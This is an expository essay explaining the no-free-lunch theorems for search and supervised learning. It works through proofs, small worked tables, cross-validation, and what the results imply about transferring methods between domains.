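# The no-free-lunch theorem and whether methods transfer across domains

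## Problems, algorithms and what counts as a domain

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about algorithms that search for good solutions and algorithms that learn from examples. David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) proved the best known of them in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Roughly, all algorithms have the same average performance over every possible problem of a given kind, if each problem counts equally, so a carefully designed method does no better on that average than blind guessing. The results bear on how well we can expect a method that has beaten its rivals on one kind of problem to do on another.

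Wolpert and Macready wrote that comparing algorithms on a few sample problems shows how they behave on those problems, and that one should be "very wary" of generalising further. Strauss and Balasubramanian go further in *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1997 paper. They argue that showing an algorithm wins on a selected set of tests also proves that it loses, on average, over all the problems outside the set. This is mathematically correct if the average gives every remaining problem the same weight. But it is a poor guide to how the algorithm will do in a particular new domain, because practitioners never draw their next problem with equal weight from all the others, a point Wolpert and Macready regard as certain.

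### Search

Suppose the baker has a new oven with four temperature settings and five baking times, and scores each loaf from 1 to 5. Each of the 20 combinations of temperature and time is a candidate solution. The objective function is the rule that gives each candidate its score, and each objective function defines one search problem. The baker does not know the function and can find a candidate's score only by baking a loaf and tasting it. A different oven or flour would give the same 20 combinations different scores, which would make it a different problem.

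An objective function f: X → Y maps a finite set X of candidates to a finite set Y of scores. The number of possible objective functions is the size of Y raised to the power of the size of X. For the baker, that is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Nearly all of them look like noise, with the score jumping erratically from one temperature to the next.

A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next candidate to try based on the candidates tried so far and their scores. A baker who always tries a setting one notch from the one that made the best loaf so far is using a rule called hill climbing. Random search, the baseline for comparison, picks untried candidates at random. It ignores the scores, so one would expect almost any sensible rule to beat it.

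Wolpert and Macready adopt two conventions that narrow what "performance" can mean. First, they count only trials of distinct candidates, so an algorithm is not penalised for revisiting one. Every distinct trial counts, including the neighbouring settings that a hill climber tests and rejects. Second, they measure performance from the scores alone and ignore computing time. Their definition of an algorithm covers most general-purpose techniques, including evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection. It excludes branch and bound, which uses the scores of partly built solutions.

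### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, the task is to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three features give eight kinds of bowl. A classifier labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible classifiers. A learning algorithm takes training data, here some bowls with their true labels, and returns a classifier. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that a searcher keeps adding data to find the best candidate, while a learner estimates the whole function from a fixed set of data.

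Suppose the eater has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked every one. Four classifiers still fit the data perfectly, because each of the two untried kinds may be tasty or not, and the data don't favour any of the four. A learner that answers "both bad" is relying on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any could not choose an answer.

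The learner's error on the two untried kinds is its off-training-set error, the measure Wolpert insists on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most of learning theory instead averages the error over all inputs, so the learner gets credit for cases it may simply have memorised.

### Domains

People seldom choose a method for a single problem. Take the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a given set of cities. Wolpert observes that someone with a particular map will usually run the same algorithm they would run on any other. They act as if they knew only that they had a travelling salesman problem, but not which one. A prior over problems, written P(f), represents this state of knowledge formally. It gives the probability of each possible problem, and is uniform when all are equally likely. For the purposes of the theorems, a domain is a class of problems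 together with how often each occurs.

How often each instance occurs matters as much as the class of problem. A courier firm with rounds of fifteen stops on a city grid and one that serves two hundred farms along valley roads both solve travelling salesman problems, but they work in different domains, and a shortcut that exploits the grid may be useless in the valleys. Conversely, exam timetabling and the allocation of radio frequencies sound unrelated, yet both can be treated as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. If similar networks turn up in both trades, the domains are close.

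This definition is hard to apply because hardly anyone can write down a real P(f). Wolpert and Macready concede that even a plausible one is often hard to determine, and they give the travelling salesman problem as an example. Wolpert supposes that thousands of person-years of work on that problem have produced algorithms suited to whatever distribution of maps interests the researchers, but that distribution remains implicit. Most benchmarks are likewise samples from domains that nobody has specified. The claim that a method works in a domain is therefore often vaguer than it sounds, even when it doesn't involve transfer to a second domain.

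### What a person may carry to a new domain

"Method" can also mean several things. The oatmeal eater who moves to another kitchen might bring the trained classifier, or might bring the algorithm that produced it and run it afresh on the new kitchen's bowls. The eater might instead bring only a way of working, such as trying the extreme cases first and keeping notes. Design methods and creativity methods like brainstorming are ways of working.

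A trained model and the algorithm that produced it can perform differently in a new domain. A classifier trained in a kitchen where every strong-smelling bowl of porridge was bad will fail in one that serves good porridge with smoked fish, but the algorithm may easily learn the new pattern from new data. The old model's failure is therefore not evidence against the algorithm, and successful retraining doesn't show that the old model transfers.

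The theorems concern algorithms, so to apply them to a trained model we must first treat the model as an algorithm. We can treat a finished classifier as a learning algorithm that ignores any new data and always gives the same answers. The formal definition permits this, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald count even the rule "always answer tasty" as a learning algorithm. If someone trains the model further in the new kitchen, the old model becomes the starting point of a new algorithm and part of its inductive bias.

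Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is the user's explicit statement of which hypotheses are under consideration. Bayesian learning, for instance, has no defined output until the user supplies a prior. In such cases, only a general procedure without a specified model transfers between domains, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to it until someone specifies the model.

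Applying the no-free-lunch theorems to a way of working takes an extra step, which Wolpert demonstrates for a fixed procedure. He imagines a scientist who compares a set list of learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means training each on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The scientist picks the algorithm with the lowest error and trains it on all the data. This whole procedure is a rule that turns data into a guess, so it is itself a learning algorithm and the theorems apply to it.

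Brainstorming has no such set list, and two teams with the same instructions will propose different things. The instructions do not settle even the probability of each proposal, and people fill the gap with what they know about the problem. If the instructions did settle the probabilities, the theorems could still apply, since Wolpert and Macready extend their results to randomised algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that the theorems clearly do not apply to methods with irreducibly informal elements, and they suggest that everyday reasoning, and perhaps scientific reasoning, may be of this kind. One could reply that any particular team would respond to each possible history of trials in some definite way, or with definite probabilities, so the team is an algorithm even if nobody can write it down. That reply seems fair, but it applies the theorem to the team together with everything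 it knows, and the brainstorming method is only one part of that.

### Where the theorems came from

David Hume raised the underlying worry in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He argued that logic cannot establish the resemblance, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and that experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives Hume's example of bread. Every loaf with a certain look has been nourishing so far, but it is still conceivable that the next one will not be. Hume did not deny that people make such inferences, and he attributed them to habit. In a later section he came close to the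 question of transfer, writing that a past experiment "loses of its force" when applied to cases that do not exactly resemble the old ones, though it keeps some force as long as some resemblance remains.

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the related argument that machine learning without bias is futile. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of how learning systems select their biases, quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, developed the idea into a law that good performance in some learning situations is offset by equally bad performance in others. Rao and colleagues (1995) replied in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* that the law is true but relevant only in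 a uniformly random universe.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the result for learning in a more general form, which he had begun to publish in 1992. He credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. The 1997 paper with Macready extended the name to search, on the ground that an algorithm that performs well on one class of problems must perform worse on the rest. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the theorems were controversial from the start because they undermined many researchers' claims to have found a superior algorithm. Wolpert has since played down the equal weighting that Rao and colleagues objected to. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he stresses instead that, loosely speaking, one algorithm generalises better than another under as many priors as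 it generalises worse.

Writers disagree about how far the theorems support Hume's scepticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that the theorems correspond to the first half of Hume's argument, which is about what pure logic can establish. The sceptical conclusion also needs the second half, which is about experience, and no theorem about averages provides that. Martin Sewell therefore goes too far when he concludes, on the web page *No Free Lunch Theorems*, that Wolpert's result formalises Hume and "calls the whole of science into question".

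People also use "no free lunch" for trade-offs in general, such as a faster car burning more fuel or a more accurate program taking longer to run. The theorem doesn't cover these. Wolpert and Macready's measure of performance excludes running time, and their theorem is about average performance across many problems, not a conflict between two goals on one problem. Others use the phrase as a nickname for Hume's problem of induction. A blog essay, *What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction*, does this openly and remarks that the result so named is about as far from being a theorem as possible. The actual theorems are narrower, and anyone who invokes one should be able to name the problems being averaged and the weight each receives.

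## The theorem for search, with its proof

The theorem for search gives equal weight to every objective function from X to Y, all 95 trillion in the baker's case. It compares algorithms by the scores they get on these functions in the same number of tries.

Write m for the number of tries and y = (y₁, …, yₘ) for a sequence of scores, such as 2, 4, 5 for a baker's first three loaves. P(y | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a obtains exactly that sequence in its first m tries on the function f. A deterministic algorithm always makes the same choice after the same history, so for such an algorithm this probability is either 0 or 1. Theorem 1 of Wolpert and Macready is that, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

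Σ_f P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, a₂)

for every m and every y, where Σ_f adds up over all the functions.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) states that, in the deterministic case, any two algorithms produce a given sequence y on the same number of functions. If one baker's rule yields the scores 2, 4, 5 on 763 billion of the functions, every other rule also yields them on 763 billion, though usually not the same ones.

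This result is stronger than equality of averages. Every sequence of scores comes up equally often under both algorithms, so they have the same average best score, the same chance of finding a 5 and the same spread between good and bad runs. Wolpert shows how odd this is by comparing an algorithm that always moves towards better scores with one that always moves towards worse ones. Averaged over all functions, the baker who heads for the worst neighbouring loaf finds good bread just as quickly as the baker who heads for the best.

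### The conditions

Both sets must be finite. Digital computers meet this condition automatically because they store numbers in a fixed number of bits, but the mathematics changes when the candidates form a continuous range. Alabert and colleagues studied random functions on the interval from 0 to 1. They found that all algorithms can still perform equally there, for instance if the scores at all points are independent of one another, or if the function is flat and only its height is unknown. But when they required finite variance and measurability, a technical condition that makes it possible to integrate the function, essentially only the flat case remained. They conclude that such cases are not really important in practice. A computer's version of a continuous problem is still finite, so Theorem 1 applies to it, but the average then includes every function whose score jumps erratically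 from one rounded number to the next.

The theorem requires that repeated tries of a candidate not count. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, the 1995 report that preceded their paper, Wolpert and Macready remove the repeats from the algorithm's record and treat what is left as the algorithm. The theorem holds for this version as long as the original cannot cycle forever among candidates it has already tried. Wolpert and Macready argue that the resources a search needs in practice usually depend on how many distinct candidates it has to evaluate.

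If repeat evaluations count, some algorithms do perform better than others on average over all problems. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms which revisit points less often have higher expected performance. This is a free lunch, but a small one, because it favours an algorithm that keeps a record of the points it has tried over one that doesn't, and gives no help in choosing between two algorithms that both keep one.

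Performance must also depend only on the scores and the order in which the algorithm obtained them. Examples are the best score so far and the number of tries before the first score of 5. Theorem 1 doesn't cover measures that depend on anything else, such as computing time or the candidates themselves. Suppose the baker pays for gas. A rule that starts with the coolest settings will have a lower gas bill for its first few loaves than one that starts with the hottest. This is true on every function, so averaging over functions doesn't remove the advantage.

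The theorem also assumes that all functions are weighted equally, although *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives exact conditions under which unequal weights lead to the same result.

### The proof

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction, showing that it holds for one try and that if it holds for m tries, it also holds for m + 1. The argument is easiest to follow for a deterministic algorithm, where the sum in the theorem is the number of functions that produce the sequence y. If |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| is the number of possible scores, the claim is that |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce y, whichever algorithm we use.

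The proof starts with one try. The algorithm picks its first candidate, x₁, before it has any scores, so it picks the same one on every function. A function produces the score y₁ if it gives that score to x₁, whatever scores it gives the other |X| − 1 candidates. There are |Y| to the power |X| − 1 such functions. For the baker this is 5¹⁹, or about 19 trillion, and the number is the same whether the first loaf goes in at the coolest setting or the hottest.

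The algorithm tries the same first m candidates on every function that gives it the scores y₁ to yₘ. It starts with the same candidate, gets the same score, therefore makes the same second choice, and so on. Its next choice, xₘ₊₁, is also the same on all of these functions.

These functions agree on the m candidates already tried and include every possible combination of scores on the rest. Since xₘ₊₁ is new, exactly 1/|Y| of them give it any particular score. So the number of functions that produce the longer sequence is the old number divided by |Y|. If the old number did not depend on the algorithm, the new one doesn't either, which completes the induction.

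Wolpert and Macready write the same step with sums. They split each function into two parts. The part covering the tried candidates determines whether the algorithm obtains the first m scores, and the part covering the untried candidates determines the next score. The web page *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists a 2001 letter in which Köppen, Wolpert and Macready give a simpler version of the proof and correct an earlier claim about a limitation of the theorem.

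The crucial step is that the functions that fit the scores so far are divided equally among the possible next scores. Suppose the baker has raised the temperature a notch at a time and obtained scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Among all the functions that fit these four scores, exactly as many give the next loaf a 1 as give it a 5. The upward trend doesn't help predict the next score under this average, because the average includes every possible way for the trend to break off. The proof doesn't show that trends are useless for prediction in real kitchens.

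By the same count, any rule finds a loaf that scores 5 within five tries on 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67 per cent, of the baker's functions. So the average that no algorithm can beat is not necessarily poor, because most of these functions have top scores scattered throughout, and blind guessing soon finds one.

If the search evaluates every candidate, m equals |X| and the count falls to one, so each complete sequence of scores comes from exactly one function. An algorithm in effect pairs each function with one possible sequence, and a different algorithm only rearranges the pairs.

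### Eight functions

A case with three candidates, a, b and c, is small enough to write out in full. If each candidate scores 0 or 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. For each function, the table lists the scores that three algorithms obtain, in the order they obtain them. The first algorithm always tries a, then b, then c. The second tries them in reverse order. The third starts at a, then moves to the neighbouring b if a scores 1 or jumps to c if a scores 0.

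| True scores of a, b, c | Order a-b-c | Order c-b-a | Reacting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

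Each column contains the same eight sequences, once each, in a different order. Suppose success means finding a 1 within two tries. An algorithm then fails only when its first two scores are both 0, which happens twice in every column, so all three algorithms succeed on six of the eight functions.

In the top four rows, the scores never decrease from a to c. On these functions, a-b-c succeeds twice and c-b-a three times. On the bottom four, a-b-c succeeds four times and c-b-a three times. The one-success lead that c-b-a has in the top half is therefore cancelled in the bottom half, and both orders succeed six times in total.

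The reacting order gains nothing overall, though it looks cleverer because it stays close to a good candidate and leaves a bad one. It succeeds on three functions in each half. No other way of reacting would gain anything either. There are only twelve deterministic algorithms for this problem, because there are three choices of first candidate, then two choices of what to do after a 0 and two after a 1. Each algorithm fails on two functions: the one with no 1s and the one whose only 1 is at the candidate the algorithm has left until last.

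Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, ran a similar check with four candidates, which gives 16 functions. He looked for a score of 0 instead of a 1 and counted the tries each order needed, recording four tries for the one function that has no 0. Each of the 24 possible fixed orders needed 30 tries in total across the 16 functions. Sroka's algorithms never react to the scores, so his check is narrower than the proof, which also covers algorithms that do.

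### Random choices, combined algorithms and changing problems

A random algorithm uses the history to set probabilities for the next candidate, then draws one. On a given function, its probability of producing a particular sequence of scores can be anything between 0 and 1. Wolpert and Macready point out that each step of their proof still works when a random algorithm replaces a deterministic one.

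Random search never succeeds on the one function of the eight that has no 1s. On each of the three functions with a single 1, it finds the 1 with probability 2/3, because it tries two of the three candidates. On the remaining four functions it always succeeds, because at most one candidate scores 0. Its success probabilities add up to 3 × 2/3 + 4, which is again six, so this baseline does exactly as well as every other algorithm.

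Theorem 1 also covers trying to do better by running two algorithms side by side for a while and then continuing with whichever has found the better scores. That whole procedure, like the scientist's use of cross-validation, is itself an algorithm.

Wolpert and Macready prove a further result about such procedures by holding the function fixed and averaging over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced the two records so far. Under this average, continuing with the algorithm that has done better yields the same later scores as continuing with the one that has done worse. They take this to mean that, without further assumptions, an algorithm's success so far on a problem is no reason to expect more success on it. But the average includes every algorithm consistent with the record, and vast numbers of these behave sensibly for ten steps and erratically afterward. The result shows that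 preferring the more successful algorithm requires an assumption about the algorithms, but since nobody chooses between algorithms of that sort, a quite mild assumption may be enough.

Theorem 2 of the 1997 paper covers problems that change during the search, as when an oven's behavior drifts with age. The search starts with one objective function, and a transformation turns the current function into another before each later try. Wolpert and Macready require that the transformation never turn two different functions into the same one. Otherwise the problems could converge on a few that happened to suit some algorithm.

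They then keep the starting function fixed and average over all the ways it could change. From the second try onwards, every algorithm obtains each sequence of scores equally often. They leave out the first try because, with the starting function fixed, one algorithm may begin at a better candidate. The result holds whether one judges a candidate by its score when it is tried or by its score at the end of the search.

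The average over all possible changes is essential. If we know how the problem changes, some algorithms can have an advantage even when every starting function counts equally. In an example from the paper, the candidates form a numbered series, and every score moves along by one place before each new try. An algorithm that moves with the scores gets the same score every time. With 20 candidates in a circle and five possible scores, it gets 5, 5, 5 on one starting function in five, while an algorithm that moves in the opposite direction does so on only one in 125. Someone who wants consistent results can therefore follow the shift without knowing anything about the function itself.

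### The inner-product formula

If Theorem 1 were all there was to say about search, it would be a mystery why some algorithms work so well. Wolpert and Macready explain it by bringing in the prior over problems, P(f). The probability that algorithm a obtains the scores y is the sum, over all functions, of the probability that it obtains them on that function times the probability that the function is the one at hand:

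P(y | m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) P(f).

This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, plus the premise that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect which problem comes up. (A developer who selects test problems after seeing where an algorithm does well breaks that premise.)

The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. One list describes the algorithm and the other, the prior, describes the world, and neither depends on the other. The algorithm does well to the extent that its large entries are in the same positions as the prior's.

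For success within two tries, with the eight functions in the order of the table, the list for a-b-c is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the list for c-b-a is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Under a uniform prior, each function has probability 1/8, and both algorithms succeed with probability 6/8. Now suppose we know only that the scores never decrease from a to c. The prior is then 1/4 for each of the first four functions and 0 for the rest, so a-b-c succeeds with probability 1/2 and c-b-a with probability 3/4.

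Let q be the probability that the function is one of the four non-decreasing functions, with equal weights within each half of the table. Then a-b-c succeeds with probability 1 − q/2, while c-b-a succeeds with probability 3/4 whatever q is. The two are equally good under the uniform prior, where q is exactly 1/2. c-b-a is the better choice if q is any higher, and a-b-c if it is any lower.

We can picture each list, and the prior, as an arrow in a space with one axis for every function. By Theorem 1, every deterministic algorithm's list contains the same number of 1s for a given sequence of scores or a given definition of success. The lists' arrows therefore have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, the line on which all the coordinates are equal, so they lie on a cone around it. In the eight-function example, the angle with the diagonal is exactly 30 degrees.

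A uniform prior points along the diagonal, so every arrow on the cone is equally close to it. When the prior tilts toward one side of the cone, the algorithms on that side perform better and those on the opposite side perform worse. Wolpert and Macready draw the cone for a space of three functions. The baker's example would need 95 trillion dimensions, but the relation between the arrows is the same.

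The formula also shows why it isn't enough for problems to have some structure. Wolpert and Macready insist that we must know the structure and choose an algorithm that reflects it. Otherwise a good result depends on a lucky match. Suppose we know that the scores run in order from one end to the other, but think they are equally likely to rise or fall. This knowledge gives no reason to prefer c-b-a to a-b-c, since each succeeds with probability 5/8. But it does give a reason to try both ends before the middle, which raises the probability to 3/4.

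Wolpert and Macready admit that it is hard in practice to find the best algorithm for a given prior. They mention work in which researchers write P(f) explicitly using Markov random fields, models that specify how the values at neighbouring points depend on one another. More often, designers restrict themselves to a class of problems and, according to Wolpert, justify their choice of algorithm with informal arguments. The formula is most useful here for stating what those arguments would have to establish.

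### What equal averages hide

Theorem 1 covers only how often each algorithm obtains each sequence of scores over all the functions. A comparison of two algorithms function by function can still be asymmetric.

Two of the orders in Sroka's table of results illustrate this. When candidate 4 is the only one that scores 0, the order 4-1-2-3 finds it on the first try and 1-2-3-4 finds it on the fourth, a difference of three tries. The order 4-1-2-3 is never more than one try slower, because after candidate 4 it checks the others in the same order as 1-2-3-4. It is faster on four functions, by seven tries in total, slower on seven functions, by one try each, and level on five. The two orders therefore take the same total number of tries across all the functions.

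The 1995 report summarizes its main result by saying that if one algorithm outperforms another on some functions, then "loosely speaking" the reverse is true on exactly as many others. Sroka's counts of four and seven show that the qualification is necessary. Only the total amounts won and lost have to balance, and Wolpert's later statement of the theorem weights each win and loss by its size.

Wolpert and Macready call this kind of asymmetry a head-to-head minimax distinction. It exists between two algorithms if one beats the other by some amount on at least one function, and the other never beats it by that amount. To prove that such distinctions occur, they constructed a pair of algorithms for three candidates and three possible scores. They also showed that the asymmetry disappears if the two algorithms try no candidate in common during the steps being compared, as with two hill climbers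 that start far apart. This fits Sroka's example, where one order's protection against a heavy loss comes from retracing the other's path.

Such a distinction can favour one algorithm over a particular rival, but in this case it cannot pick out a best one. A person who dreads falling far behind a competitor might use it to choose 4-1-2-3 over 1-2-3-4, even with no idea which function will come up. The order 4-1-2-3 comes from 1-2-3-4 by moving the last candidate to the front. Repeating this move gives 3-4-1-2, then 2-3-4-1, then 1-2-3-4 again, and each order has the same kind of advantage over the one before it.

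A related result by Corne and Knowles, whose abstract *No Free Lunch Theorems* reproduces, suggests a similar conclusion. They studied problems with several objectives at once, and measures that compare two algorithms' results directly instead of scoring each separately. When one such measure is summed over a whole space of problems, every algorithm outperforms some other algorithm, so outperforming another algorithm in this way is not evidence that an algorithm is good.

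Nobody knew in 1997 how common or how large these asymmetries are, and Wolpert still listed them among the open questions in 2020. He speculated that they might eventually justify some methods, such as cross-validation, that nearly everyone uses but nobody can defend from first principles. To do so, a method's advantage would have to hold against all the serious alternatives and not form a cycle, as it does among Sroka's four orders.

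## The theorem for learning from examples

In learning from examples, the unknown is the target, the true rule that gives each input its label. Wolpert's 1996 result is, loosely, that for any two learning algorithms A and B, A beats B on as many targets as B beats A, when they are compared by expected error on inputs outside the training set. The result holds for zero-one loss, which counts 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one, and for similar loss functions.

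Schaffer's conservation law of 1994 is the same idea expressed as gains and losses in accuracy on unseen inputs, relative to guessing. A learner that gets 70 per cent of yes/no labels right, for example, is 20 points above guessing. Over all possible learning situations, every learner's gains and losses add up to zero.

### The proof by counting

Suppose the oatmeal eater has now tried five of the eight kinds of bowl, and all five were bad. Each of the three untried kinds may be tasty or bad, so 2³ = 8 targets fit the data. The table shows how many mistakes each of three learners makes on the untried kinds. "Same again" predicts that all three are bad, "contrary" predicts that all three are tasty, and "mixed" predicts that only the second is tasty.

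| True labels of the untried kinds | Same again | Contrary | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad, bad | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| bad, bad, tasty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad, tasty, bad | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| bad, tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, bad, bad | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| tasty, bad, tasty | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| tasty, tasty, bad | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty, tasty | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Each column adds up to 12 mistakes, an average of 1.5 per target. The other five possible predictions give the same total. Whatever a learner predicts for an untried kind, it is right for four of the eight targets and wrong for the other four, so it averages half a mistake per kind, or 1.5 across the three kinds.

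The average is the same however the first five bowls tasted. There are 32 ways to label those five, and each leaves eight possible targets for the rest. A learner averages 1.5 mistakes in every group of eight, so it also averages 1.5 over all 256 targets. How common each kind of bowl is doesn't matter either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Schaffer and Wolpert allow any distribution of inputs and put equal weights only on the ways of labelling them. If hot bowls are much more common than cold ones, mistakes about hot bowls count for more, but a learner is still wrong about an untried hot bowl on half the targets.

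The noisy case, where a kind of bowl is tasty on some days and bad on others, works in much the same way. A target then gives each kind a probability of being tasty, and the average gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1. Predicting "tasty" or "bad" for an untried kind again has an average error of 1/2.

With the training data fixed, the phrase "as many" is exact, unlike in search. "Same again" and "mixed" disagree only about the second untried kind. If one of them wins on a target, reversing that target's label for that kind gives a new target that still fits the data and on which the other learner wins by the same amount. So a comparison on fixed data can't be lopsided the way Sroka's search orders were. A lopsided comparison could arise only after averaging over the different training sets that one target might produce, and Wolpert hopes to find a reason for preferring cross-validation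 in that average.

### Why only unseen cases count

Both results would fail if the score included the five bowls already tried. Over all eight kinds, a learner that remembers what it tasted and guesses the rest makes 1.5 mistakes on average, while one that reverses every label it has seen makes 6.5. Averaging over targets doesn't remove this difference, because the data already determine five of the labels. Wolpert excludes these cases, as he excludes repeated candidates in search, because we usually don't want to measure the ability to reproduce known answers.

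The choice is less clearly right when labels are noisy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that a learner then still has something to learn about inputs it has already seen, since one bad bowl doesn't show how often bowls of that kind are bad.

Whether learners tie also depends on the loss function, which scores their mistakes. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that some loss functions do favor some learners over others. One is quadratic loss, which squares the distance between the prediction and the truth. Suppose a tasty bowl counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. A learner that always answers 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 on every untried bowl, while one that answers 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. The cautious learner does better even though it never looks at the data. If the loss is the distance itself and not its square, the learners tie again. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, caution then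 makes very good and very bad results rarer, but every learner's expected error is 1/2.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert's best-known illustration compares two scientists who choose from the same list of learning algorithms. Scientist A uses cross-validation and picks the algorithm with the lowest error on the held-back data, while scientist B uses anti-cross-validation and picks the one with the highest. Both procedures count as learning algorithms, so by the theorem they have the same average off-training-set error.

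The oatmeal table contains a small example of this. If the list consists of "always bad" and "always tasty", then after five bad bowls the first has been right every time and the second wrong every time. A therefore makes the predictions in the "same again" column and B makes those in the "contrary" column. Each beats the other on four of the eight targets.

Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer B's procedure, and he regards cross-validation as close to a formal version of the scientific method, which judges theories by data gathered after they were proposed. But he argues that the preference for A's procedure must correspond to some prior over targets. He says that nobody has managed to write this prior down and that nobody disputes it, although scientists argue about nearly every other prior.

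Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, presented numerical examples to show that cross-validation is no exception to the rule that no algorithm is good under every prior, as some researchers had thought it was. Goutte replied in 1997, in an abstract quoted on the web page *No Free Lunch Theorems*, that a stricter use of cross-validation gives the expected results on simple examples. They can both be right, because a method can succeed on particular examples and still do no better than others on average over all targets.

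The same argument applies to a person's record across problems. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each supply a search algorithm for every problem they receive. Each input is a problem, and its label is the professor whose algorithm did better on it. One rule predicts that the professor who has won most often will win next time, and another predicts the reverse. The theorem implies that the two rules tie, even if Jones only ever supplies random search. Someone who expects the winner on past benchmarks to win the next one is using the first rule, and needs an assumption about how the next problem relates to the old ones.

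### What a held-out test can establish

A held-out test is still useful. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee for a simple version of cross-validation, which splits n examples in half, trains k candidate algorithms on the first half, and keeps the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the second half. That classifier's expected error is at most √(log k / n) above the best candidate's, whatever distribution the examples come from. With 10,000 examples and 100 candidates, the bound is about 2.1 percentage points. If the method instead keeps the classifier with the most mistakes, the expected error is at most the same amount below the worst candidate's.

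A and B tie even though one ends up near the best candidate and the other near the worst, because the best and the worst have almost the same error when all targets are weighted equally. With a million untried inputs, nearly every target agrees with any given classifier on about half of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that, if there are many possible inputs and enough examples to make the guarantee tight, we should expect every candidate to have an error close to 1/2.

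So the result shows that held-out testing cannot make up for a list on which no candidate suits the domain, but it doesn't show that testing picks badly when some candidates are better than others. The guarantee also assumes that all examples, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution. The eater can therefore use a test on one kitchen's bowls to decide which classifier to trust in that kitchen, but the guarantee doesn't cover bowls from another kitchen.

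### Theorems 10 and 11

Theorem 10 of the 1997 paper is about choosing between two search algorithms based on their results so far on one problem. Wolpert and Macready call the procedure "rational" if it continues with the algorithm that has done better, and "irrational" if it continues with the other. Both procedures lead to the same later scores, averaged over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced those results.

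The reason is that a deterministic algorithm is in effect a list that gives the next candidate for every possible history. A record fixes only the entries used so far. Suppose the baker has tested two rules on five different settings each, and their best loaves scored 4 and 2. Ten settings remain. If we average over every rule that could have produced the first record, the next new setting is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the same is true of the second record. The expected score of the next new loaf is therefore the average over the ten untried settings, whichever rule the baker keeps.

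Theorem 10 counts every pair of records equally, though some records are more likely than others on a given problem. Theorem 11 weights them by how likely they are, and the two procedures still tie. Since both theorems hold for every problem, an assumption about the problems alone cannot justify staying with the algorithm that is ahead. Wolpert and Macready suggest, by analogy with a result in supervised learning, that the irrational procedure often does better if the average includes only algorithms that suit the prior. They did not know which set of algorithms would make the rational procedure better.

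Theorems 10 and 11 give little reason to distrust a held-out test of a finished classifier. A search algorithm that has performed well so far may behave quite differently on its next step, but a finished classifier's answer for every input is already fixed when it is tested. If the test cases are a random sample, its error on them is evidence about its error on the remaining cases.

### The worst-case theorem in textbooks

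Many students learn a different result under the name "no-free-lunch theorem". It appears in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, and applies to any learner that predicts yes/no labels. If the number of training examples is at most half the number of possible inputs, there is some distribution of labelled examples on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner has no error on it. The error covers all inputs, including those in the training data.

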